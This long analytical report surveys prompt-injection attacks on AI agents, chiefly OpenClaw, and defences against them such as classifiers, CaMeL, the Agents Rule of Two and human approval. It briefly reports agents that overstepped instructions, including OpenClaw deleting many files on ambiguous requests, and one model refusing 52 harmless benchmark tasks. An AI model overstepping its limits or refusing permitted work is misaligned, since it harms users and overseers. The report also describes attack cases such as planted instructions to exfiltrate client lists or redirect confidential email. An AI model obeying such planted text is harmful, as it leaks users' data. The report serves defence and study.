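Success rates depend mainly on which model an agent uses and who designs the test. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a November 2026 test that imitates office work, planted instructions succeeded in 2.4% of runs against the most resistant model and 91.4% against the least resistant. Developers' own tests of some of the same models give much lower figures.

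### How a test works

The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, along with the files it needs. One file contains a planted instruction, for example to upload the client list to an outside address. The list is fake and the tester owns the address, so no real data leaks. Afterwards, the tester checks whether the agent took the harmful action. The attack success rate is the share of test attacks in which it did.

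A program can check this by looking for the client list at the outside address, which gives a definite answer. A person or another model can instead read the log of tool calls and judge what happened. This also works for harm that leaves no such trace, such as a misleading summary. Either way, the tester has to decide what counts as success. For example, an agent that opens the client list but asks the user before uploading it has followed part of the planted instruction without leaking anything.

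The tester also decides whether the attacker may adapt. With a fixed set of attacks, every model faces the same text, but developers can train their models on attacks that have become public. An adaptive attacker sees how the model responds and rewrites the attack until it works or the attempts run out. For adaptive attacks, some testers report the share of attempts that succeeded, while others report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded, which can be many times higher.

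Most tests don't show why an attack works, because they vary the models, tasks and attacks all at once. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) uses an adaptive method, drawn from a study of 14 models, to isolate individual variables. *PIBench* (Roelofs, Schmitt and Eber, 2026) had 16 models assess loan applications with and without tags that marked outside content as untrusted, which can show how much the tags help.

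### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor, a security vendor, built its test from GDPval, OpenAI's collection of realistic professional tasks, and inserted attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. The attackers' goals included data exfiltration, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. It ran each case five times on each model at medium effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it acts). Fixed automatic checks determined whether an attack had worked.

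| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | Published 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 22.4% | ±5.9 |
| Inkling 2 Small | Thinking Machines | 30.0% | ±6.5 |
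| Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | 30.5% | ±6.5 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | Alibaba | 36.2% | ±6.8 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 37.1% | ±6.8 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | 38.6% | ±6.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines | 39.0% | ±6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | DeepSeek | 49.5% | ±7.1 |
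| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | DeepSeek | 51.4% | ±7.1 |
| Beam 1.0 501B A23B | Reflection | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

PromptArmor gives an overall rate of 34.9% for its "original 21 models". The rates in the table average 34.9% without Gemini 4 Carbon, so that model was probably added later.

Every rate in the table corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 210, which suggests 42 cases with five runs each. The five runs of a case are not independent, because a model that falls for a planted instruction once will often do so again when given the same task and text. The published margins are about what 200 independent runs would produce, so they probably overstate the precision of the results. In the extreme case, where all five runs of a case always end the same way, each model would have only 42 independent results, and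 the margin for Claude Fable 5.2 would be about ±9 points instead of ±4.2.

The test therefore can't establish whether GPT-6 Astra is really more resistant than Claude Fable 5.2, but it shows that both are far more resistant than Grok 4.5. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% is only five successes, which could be five different attacks that each worked once or one attack that worked every time.

PromptArmor also has an interest in high figures because it sells protection and advertises the test as having the highest success rates against every developer's leading models. It set out to find attacks that work, so the results help estimate what a skilled attacker could do, but they would overstate the danger from the crude text that surveys have found on public websites.

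### Why other figures differ

OpenAI measured much lower attack success rates for GPT-5.6 Sol than PromptArmor did. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time in OpenAI's tests, against 33.3% in FrontierBreach. Direct attacks, generated by a model called GPT-Red that OpenAI trained to find such attacks, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in its test environments, not the probability of a breach at a customer.

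Results for Claude Opus 5 vary similarly. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts. FrontierBreach reported a success rate of 10.0%. All three results can be correct because the tests used different attacks and tasks.

The type of work can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without Anthropic's additional safeguards and 57.1% with them. The coding result is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a company whose agent browses the web.

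The safeguards matter especially for self-hosted agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company tested Claude Opus 5.5 without the extra protections it applies in its own products. Someone who connects OpenClaw directly to a model can't assume they will get every protection in the supplier's own browser or coding agent.

Tests also define success differently. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. An attack succeeded only if it hijacked the agent and kept the user from noticing. This excludes attacks that the agent carries out but mentions in its answer, so it should produce lower rates than a test that counts every harmful action. Dziemian (2026), writing for Gray Swan, reported that no model was immune. British and American government institutes, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design the competition,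 so it is less dependent on one firm's interests than FrontierBreach.

At the other extreme, *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026), published in August for Alice, another security vendor, found that all eight models failed in most of 147 hostile scenarios, which covered seven kinds of work in seven industries. In FrontierBreach, attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against only three of the 22 models. Some of the difference may come from newer models, but the two vendors' results would probably have differed even for the same models, because each vendor wrote its own attacks and scoring rules.

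Developers also report their results differently, so a buyer could not have ranked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from their spring 2026 safety documents. According to VentureBeat's comparison of those documents, Anthropic published results for four kinds of work and showed for three of them how attack success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind, using known attacks, and Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

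### Figures for OpenClaw and other complete agents

*A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a widely quoted 57% pass rate for OpenClaw on robustness to prompt injection, meaning the agent failed in 43% of the cases. OpenClaw ran without a sandbox, using the model MiniMax M2.1. An automated judge and human reviewers examined the full record of each run and agreed every time.

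The audit had only 34 cases across six kinds of risk, and the published percentages fit four passes out of seven for prompt injection. With so few cases, the true pass rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 90%. The category also mixed direct attacks by the user with instructions hidden in outside content. The 57% is therefore a poor guide to how OpenClaw performs with a current model. The audit's worst result was for ambiguous instructions, with no attacker involved. In every case, OpenClaw guessed what the user wanted and took drastic actions, such as deleting large numbers of files.

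*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* used 205 test cases grouped by attackers' tactics. With Kimi K2.5, OpenClaw disclosed credentials in 4 of 14 cases. With GPT-5.4 mini, none of the 12 attempts to run malicious code succeeded, but attempts to gather information about the system often did. The test cases cover more than prompt injection, but the results support Shan and colleagues' earlier finding that OpenClaw's safety varies with the model.

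The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ), a June rating of 100 agents, scored how many ways an attacker could reach each agent, how much damage a hijacked agent could do, and what defences it had. It is often mistaken for an attack test. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026), for example, carried the headline that only 11% "survive a single hostile document". The 11% were agents that combined a large attack surface with strong defences, so an agent with a small attack surface would fall outside that group even if it were very safe. The rating is more useful for its finding that coding agents and agents that operate a computer have the most exposure and the weakest defences.

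### What happens when attackers keep trying

An attacker can send more than one hostile document. If each has a 2.4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 50 has about a 70% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.976^50).

The general formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is the success rate per document and *n* is the number of documents. It gives these results for three of the most resistant models in FrontierBreach:

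| Model and rate per document | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 50 | Documents needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, 2.4% | 22% | 70% | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 7.6% | 55% | 98% | 9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 10.0% | 65% | 99.5% | 7 |

Repeated attempts are not independent, and their cumulative success rate rises more slowly than it would if they were. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan test in which a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten attempts and in more than 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. The gap was larger for Claude Opus 4.6, where a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The measured rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts, a level that independent attempts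 would have passed by the eighth.

Some situations are much easier to attack than others. Repeated tries soon succeed in the easy ones, while the rest may resist almost anything. Suppose Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.4% came from 42 cases, with the attack always working in one and never in the other 41. An attacker who picked one case at random and repeated it 50 times would still have only a 2.4% chance of success, but one who tried all 42 would be certain to succeed. Fifty injections with similar text are therefore less dangerous than the formula suggests, while 50 different approaches can be more dangerous.

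*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research into red teams, the people or programs that attack a system to test it. A large collection of successful attacks can be one attack repeated thousands of times. Training on more attacks even made agents easier to hijack.

An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the success rate with every try, and an injection that works on one employee's agent will probably work on a colleague's if both use the same model.

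If fifty hostile documents have an average success rate of 2.4%, the expected number of successes is 1.2, whether or not the attempts are independent. If the attempts are closely correlated, a company is more likely to have no successes, but also more likely to have many at once.

These rates apply only to hostile documents, which are rare on the open web. Khodayari and colleagues found eight per million pages, so an agent that read 1,000 pages a day would encounter roughly three a year. Fifty serious attempts would normally mean that someone had targeted the company, which takes little effort by email.

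### Have models become more resistant?

The leading models have improved considerably within a year. In late 2025, attackers given 100 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 63% of cases, and The Decoder reported rates as high as 92% for rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1. On Gray Swan's newer indirect-injection benchmark, the success rate after 15 attempts was 5.5% against Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, and 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, released in July. The fall from 63% to 2.0% exaggerates the progress because the benchmarks differ. The two results on the newer benchmark are comparable.

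Coding agents improved as well. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm that summarised Anthropic's June system card, gives a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive attacks on Claude Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In September, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external benchmark for indirect injection. Later that month, it reported that Claude Opus 5.5 roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every injection test in its system card, though the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

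The success rate of indirect prompt injections against OpenAI's models fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.87% for GPT-6 Sol, if the two rounds of testing were comparable. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports the newer figure, along with 99.99% robustness to direct attacks. Developers have come much closer to solving direct injection than indirect injection, the kind that companies worry about.

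FrontierBreach supports the trend, but not for every developer. xAI's rate fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7, and Meta's fell from 38.6% for Muse Spark 1.1 to 15.2% for Muse Wonder. The changes at Alibaba and Z.ai were within the margins of error. Moonshot's rate rose from 31.4% for Kimi K3 to 50.0% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, more than the published margins can explain. A company can't assume that a model is safer because it is newer or better at ordinary work, so it has to repeat its injection tests whenever it changes models.

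Perfect scores also call for caution. No attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which is an excellent result, but a true success rate of about 2% on similar scenarios could still produce it by chance. The scenarios were also Anthropic's own, and in FrontierBreach, attacks on the same model succeeded in 10% of runs.

### Do better models overturn the early warnings?

These results weaken one part of the case against OpenClaw. In January 2026, a company could reasonably assume that a competent attacker would succeed within a few tries against any model. In March, Gemini 3.1 Pro followed an instruction that Shan and colleagues had hidden in a file. Gemini 4 Carbon now resists nearly 98% of the attacks in a test designed to defeat the best models. Choosing such a model makes a successful attack much less likely, and Palo Alto Networks' description of the danger as "unmanageable"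 looks too strong for simple, low-risk tasks.

But Palo Alto Networks and Microsoft objected mainly to OpenClaw's design, which a better model doesn't change. The owner also chooses the model, and FrontierBreach's rates for Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.5 differ by a factor of 38. An employee who switches to a cheaper model could undo most of the improvement.

The remaining rate is also too high for an agent that can do serious harm. Suppose a company expects 50 hostile documents a year and will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the success rate per document can be at most about 0.02%, roughly 120 times lower than Gemini 4 Carbon's. A tester would need about 15,000 independent attacks with no successes to demonstrate such a rate with reasonable confidence. FrontierBreach appears to have 210 runs per model, so even a score of zero would not demonstrate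 it.

Hu and colleagues argue that agents need reliability close to that of safety-critical software, because asking the model again can't restore a deleted file or undo a password leak. That standard is right for irreversible actions but too strict to apply to everything an agent does.

An agent that summarises public web pages, with no private data and no tools for changing anything, could tolerate an injection success rate of 5% or even 10%. The worst likely result is a misleading summary, which the reader can check against the source before making an important decision. An agent that drafts replies to customers could also tolerate a few percent if it sees only the conversation it is answering and a person reads each draft before sending it. The company would have to ensure that the draft can't leak data through an image or a link before anyone reads it.

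Even a 2.4% success rate is too high for an agent that reads mail from strangers, can open customer records and sends messages by itself, since one successful injection could expose thousands of people's data. It is also too high for an agent that can make payments or run commands on live business systems. No published rate is low enough to rely on the model as the only safeguard for such work.

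## Can the model or the agent's design stop prompt injection?

Better training and filters make prompt injection less likely to succeed, but attackers who adapt to them still get through. A different design can guarantee that planted text never adds an action to the agent's plan. This design makes the agent complete fewer tasks, and the attacker can still feed it false information.

### Training, markers and filters

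Developers have three main ways to make a model resist planted text. They can train it to rank instructions by source, so that a user's request outranks anything in a web page. They can mark outside text as untrusted, as OpenClaw does. Or they can add a classifier, a separate model that flags likely attacks.

Published defences of all three kinds looked strong until researchers tried attacks designed to defeat them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero. Some protected against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden output. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Against a method that marks text by its source, for example, the success rate rose from about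 1% with fixed attacks to more than 95% with adapted ones.

These rates don't predict what a company would face. The attackers had large computing budgets and sometimes saw a detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending email would not see. But the study showed that a good score against fixed attacks is weak evidence that a defense will stop a determined attacker.

Some work from 2026 still tests defenses with fixed attacks. *Know Thy Enemy* (2026) trained models on varied injections and taught them to reason about each instruction they read. In one set of tests using three standard attack patterns, its method resisted 92% to 98% of indirect injections, compared with 10% to 26% for a model without this training. Meta SecAlign, an older training method, resisted 80% to 96% in the same tests. Nasr and colleagues had beaten Meta SecAlign 96% of the time with adaptive attacks, so these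 tests don't show how well the new method would resist an adaptive attacker.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a study from November, did use adaptive attacks. It reports that human-written attacks from Gray Swan's competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers then built a swarm of AI agents that search for working injections and share what they find. The swarm defeated even the most resistant models in its strongest configurations. It also worked better when built from more capable models, so progress in AI helps attackers as well as defenders.

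OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that filters on incoming text are also weak against the most effective attacks, which now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people. In a 2025 example, an email about a company restructuring claimed that the reader's assistant had authority to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. The attack worked in half of the tests. To stop it, a filter would have to detect that the claim was false, often without the necessary context. Filters still stop cruder attacks, which make up most of what surveys have found on public websites.

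Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a filter for the company's coding agent, Claude Code, that also examines actions. One classifier scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to suspicious text. Another checks risky actions before they run. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so text on a web page can't reach it directly. If a hijacked agent tries to upload a password file, this classifier compares the upload with what the user asked for.

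In Anthropic's tests, the action classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts at data theft and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions with no attacker involved.

Anthropic also commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against three Claude models with the filter on. Only 0.09% had succeeded without it, so the filter had almost nothing to stop. The results are more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's equivalent filter cut the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. That is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the attacks that would otherwise work still get through. The attacks were optimised against an older Claude model,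 and an attacker who adapted to either filter might do better.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", assumes that planted text will sometimes deceive a model and limits what happens next. Researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published it in 2025, building on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an assistant between two models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

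1. A privileged model receives the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a short program before any model reads untrusted text.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It stores the results as named values, which the privileged model doesn't see.
3. When the plan needs a fact from outside text, the interpreter gives that text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools. It can only return values in the form that the plan specifies, such as an email address.
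4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may read it. It also tracks which values depend on which others, so a summary of a confidential file remains linked to the file's labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code checks the tool, the details of the call and the labels. It then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose the purchasing employee's agent used this design. The employee asks it to research the packaging supplier and write a one-page summary. The privileged model writes a plan to search for the supplier, fetch the first five results, extract the products, prices and certificates from each page, and save a summary.

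One of the five pages is the attacker's and contains the paragraph telling AI assistants to run a command. Only the quarantined model reads that page. Even if that model tries to follow the instruction, the attacker's program never reaches the laptop, because the model has no shell and no line of the plan runs a command. The page can still give a false price or claim a certificate that the supplier doesn't hold, and the summary may repeat the false information.

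The labels and policies matter when the plan sends data out. Suppose the employee also asks the agent to find the supplier's sales address online and email the company's expected order volumes to that address. The attacker's page gives the attacker's address instead. The plan doesn't change, because it already called for taking the recipient from a web page. But the labels show that the address came from the web and that only purchasing staff may read the volumes, so a policy can block the email. Without such a policy, the attacker receives the volumes.

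### The guarantee and its cost

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls CaMeL's main guarantee control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only the actions in a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Outside text can't add a branch to the plan, but it can affect which branch runs. For example, if the plan is to request a quote only from a certified supplier, a false certificate can trigger the request.

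The guarantee applies to one agent at a time. Companies often have a coordinating agent that delegates work to other agents. If it pastes an attacker's text from a web page into its instructions to an email agent, the email agent treats that text as a trusted request. In a demonstration by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents that each used CaMeL leaked job applicants' details this way. The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, passes outside data separately from the instruction, so the receiving agent's planner never reads the data.

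They tested the extension on a version of AgentDojo that they adapted for teams of agents. AgentDojo is a standard benchmark in which agents do office and travel tasks under attack. The tests covered 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked cases per model.

| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with multi-CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
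| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 52.6% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 66.0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 24.7% | 36.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 7.2% | 2.1% | 0% |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 are low partly because it refused 52 of the harmless tasks. It may have refused them because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45 tasks, its completion rate fell from 91.1% to 84.4%. In a separate test on industrial maintenance, the rate fell from 88.4% to 67.9% for Claude Fable 5 and from 87.5% to 79.5% for GPT-5.5. Across these tests, the two strongest models lost between 7 and 21 percentage points.

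Most of the failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that learns a supplier's prices are in a separate file can open that file, but an agent with CaMeL can do so only if its plan allowed for it. Stronger models generally lose less performance because they write better plans.

With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped a serious problem, but the agent failed three quarters of its tasks. With GPT-5.5, it lowered task completion by about 21 points with no measurable security gain, because none of the attacks had worked on that model anyway. But these were fixed attacks, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a success rate of zero doesn't show immunity to stronger ones. CaMeL's main value is protection against attacks that nobody has written yet, which a benchmark of known attacks can't measure. The researchers also ran the tests with no policies,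 so the figures exclude the further loss from refusing calls such as the misdirected email about order volumes.

The 2025 version of CaMeL, which did enforce policies, completed 67% of tasks on the original AgentDojo, according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025). Tallam and Miller attribute many of the failures to CaMeL treating all untrusted data as equally risky. They work for SentinelAI, a security company, and propose their own additions to the design.

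### What CaMeL leaves open

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. If someone persuades an employee to paste a malicious instruction into the chat, the privileged model will base its plan on it. CaMeL also doesn't check the agent's final response to the user. Tallam and Miller give the example of a PDF containing an instruction for the reader to forward the file to an outside address. The agent can't act on the instruction, but its summary may repeat it, and the employee may then forward the file.

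Data can also leak indirectly. If a plan fetches an outside page once for every unit in a confidential order, the page's owner can count the requests and learn the size of the order. Tallam and Miller suggest capping such loops or combining the requests into one.

Writing and maintaining the policies is a large job for a company with hundreds of tools. Each policy also checks only a single call at the moment it happens. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such a policy can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to resolve or escalate a security ticket before it finishes. Their system, CaMeLoT, checks the plan against such rules before anything runs and has the model repair a plan that breaks one.

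*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) argues more broadly that confidence in defences outside the model is premature, because researchers have mostly tested them on fixed attacks. The same mistake made earlier defences look strong. This criticism applies less to CaMeL's block on new actions, which follows from the design, than to the labels and policies, where one mistake can let data through. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge such a mistake in the existing software, which can leave a value labelled as trusted even though it depends on an untrusted condition.

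CaMeL doesn't suit some work at all, such as carrying out the installation steps in a document, because it is designed to stop agents from obeying instructions in outside text. It can be adapted to agents that operate a computer through its screen, although they normally look at the screen before choosing each step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) does this with a plan, written in advance, that has branches for what the screen might show. CaMeL is best suited to routine jobs with predictable steps, such as processing invoices, and least suited to the open-ended tasks that attract people to OpenClaw.

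### The Agents Rule of Two

A company can apply a simpler principle, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), without rebuilding the agent. Jin and colleagues applied this standard to OpenClaw. In any one session, an agent may do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change things or communicate externally. An agent that needs to do all three must be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta intends the rule as a stopgap until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

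OpenClaw has all three properties, so it would need supervision, but by default it runs commands without asking. An owner could comply by removing any one of them, but the agent would become less useful. Without untrusted input, the purchasing agent could read colleagues' documents but couldn't research a supplier on the web. Without sensitive access, it could do the research on a separate machine but couldn't compare the supplier's prices with past orders. Without external action, it could read both the web and internal records but would need approval for every command and message. It also couldn't freely choose which web addresses to open, because it could leak data by including it in an address.

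Meta also allows an agent's capabilities to change during a session. The purchasing agent could first browse the web without access to company files. The software would then disable its web access and messaging for the rest of the session before letting it open past orders. The attacker's paragraph would still be in the context and could distort the comparison, but the agent couldn't send the order data out.

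The rule treats each new session as a fresh start. A company using OpenClaw would have to count all sessions that share a memory as one session, as it would for Willison's test, and treat third-party skills as untrusted input.

Meta gives no test results for the rule. Like the lethal trifecta, the rule protects better against the theft of private data than against other harms. Meta acknowledges that it doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in an answer, and that a user may blindly confirm a warning.

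### Does human approval work?

People approve almost everything agents ask them to approve. Anthropic first put the approval rate for permission requests in Claude Code at 93%, and in August 2026 at 97%. Most requests are harmless, so these rates don't prove that people are careless. But Anthropic also found that 62% of users had at some point stopped some requests from appearing, either by bypassing permissions or by choosing "don't ask again" for shell commands.

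A controlled experiment funded by Anthropic gives better evidence. In it, 1,053 professional testers worked on coding tasks with an agent, and at one point in each session the researchers replaced a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, as one would expect if approval becomes a habit.

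Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approvals with its own classifier. The testers also worked in an artificial environment and had less to lose than employees using their own systems. But even if real employees caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. Many planted instructions would be harder to spot than these commands, because they lead to actions that look like ordinary work.

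People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may have rejected some plans because they disagreed about how to do the work, not because they were concerned about safety. Still, the difference suggests that a company should ask for approval rarely and only when the answer matters. Tallam and Miller propose three tiers, in which the agent reads permitted data freely, asks for a quick confirmation before some changes to the user's own files, and needs strong approval for anything irreversible or visible outside the company.

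Reviewers also need enough information to judge a request. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to show them the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. For example, a reviewer who sees only "send email" can't tell that the agent is about to send the customer list to an unknown address.

OpenAI's guide also says that advisory checks, such as a review model's, should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. Anthropic similarly still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For a payment, this could mean both a fixed limit in the payment software and a person's approval.

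### Designs in use in 2026

Claude Code's auto mode, which combines the two classifiers, became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend auto mode to most of its Claude apps. Auto mode causes users little inconvenience. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes, though these customers may already have differed from the rest. OpenClaw doesn't have auto mode, even when it runs on a Claude model.

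OpenAI uses a limited form of information-flow control in ChatGPT. Its Safe Url feature is designed to detect when the assistant is about to send information it learned in the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and has the agent try another way. The check also covers ChatGPT's Atlas browser and its Deep Research agent, which was the target of ShadowLeak.

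Safe Url focuses on the last step of a data theft and lets the agent change its plan as it reads, so it avoids CaMeL's main drawback. Its guarantee is also narrower than CaMeL's. OpenAI says its link safeguards guarantee that an agent won't quietly leak a user's data through a web address, but they don't guarantee that a page is truthful or free of harmful instructions.

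## Should a company ban, isolate or manage such agents?

Most companies will need all three responses, for different agents. A company should ban agents that employees install for themselves and allow isolated trials on data whose loss would do little harm. It should put an agent into regular use only under controls that the agent can't change. The choice depends mostly on what the agent can read and do, and less on which product it is.

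| Response | What it prevents | What it costs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Attacks through agents on machines and accounts the company controls | The work the agent would have done, and the effort of enforcement | Agents on personal devices that connect to company accounts |
| Isolate | The spread of an attack to employees' own files and accounts | Separate machines and accounts, and any task that needs real data | Theft or misuse of whatever the company gave the agent |
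| Manage | Actions that break the company's rules | Staff to write rules, answer alerts and maintain more software | Harmful actions that the rules permit, and flaws in the controls |

### Who banned OpenClaw in 2026

The clearest bans came from South Korea. In early February, the internet company Kakao confirmed that it had restricted OpenClaw on its internal network and work devices. Financial News (2026) reported that the search engine company Naver and the second-hand marketplace Danggeun (Karrot) were also blocking the agent. The newspaper described these as the first formal bans on a specific AI tool by Korean companies since the restrictions on the Chinese model DeepSeek a year earlier. Asia Business Daily reported the same bans but also found people in the industry who praised the agent's usefulness.

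One unnamed Meta executive told their team to keep OpenClaw off their regular work laptops or risk losing their jobs, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. This doesn't establish a ban across Meta, although some headlines imply one. In the same report, Jason Grad told the 20 employees of a technology startup to keep the agent off company hardware and "away from work-linked accounts".

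At first, China's industry ministry warned about insecure OpenClaw installations and urged organisations to review their exposure but did not ban the software, according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. On 11 March, Bloomberg reported that government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, had received notices against installing OpenClaw on office devices. Some of its unnamed sources said the restrictions also covered personal phones on a company's network.

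Bloomberg Law (2026), The Star (2026) and Parashuraman (2026), writing for Reuters, carried the story under nearly the same headline, *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies*. They count as one source, because the first two ran Bloomberg's report and Reuters could not immediately verify it. Later that month, China also published security guidance for OpenClaw's users, cloud providers and developers, so the notices were not part of a general ban.

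Lin (2026) wrote that the default stance of IT in most organisations is to ban platforms like OpenClaw. The claim appears in *OpenClaw Enterprise*, the project's own announcement on 29 September of a version for companies. Lin based it on feedback from organisations and gave no survey figures. The announcement promoted a product designed to overcome such bans, so "most" is better read as an impression than a measurement.

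### What a ban misses

Blocking an agent on office computers doesn't stop employees from running it on their own laptops. *The Clawdbot (Moltbot) Enterprise AI Risk* (Balilti, 2026), written for the vendor Token Security, gives the example of an employee who runs the agent at home and connects it to the company's Slack workspace. When the employee asks over WhatsApp for last quarter's revenue, the agent searches Slack, reads confidential documents and sends back a summary. This involves no attack, but company data has passed through a personal machine and a consumer messaging service, which the company's DLP software doesn't cover.

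To keep an employee's home agent out of Slack, a company has to control access to its accounts as well as the software on its machines. The agent can't read Slack without a token or an OAuth consent. Microsoft recommends requiring an administrator's approval before an outside application receives powerful permissions, and monitoring changes to the permissions of existing applications. An agent that operates the employee's browser might get around these controls by using a session that is already signed in. Companies can reduce that risk by accepting sign-ins only from devices they manage.

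Some unapproved agents run on company machines, where security staff can find them. In *OpenClaw*, Yahalom (2026) reported that the security vendor Astrix had alerted customers to employees' OpenClaw installations on corporate computers, often with critical configuration errors. In several cases, an attacker could have gained remote access to the employee's device and lasting access to systems such as Salesforce and GitHub. Microsoft published search queries that find OpenClaw by its current and former names. These queries would miss a renamed copy, so finding nothing is weak evidence that nobody is using it.

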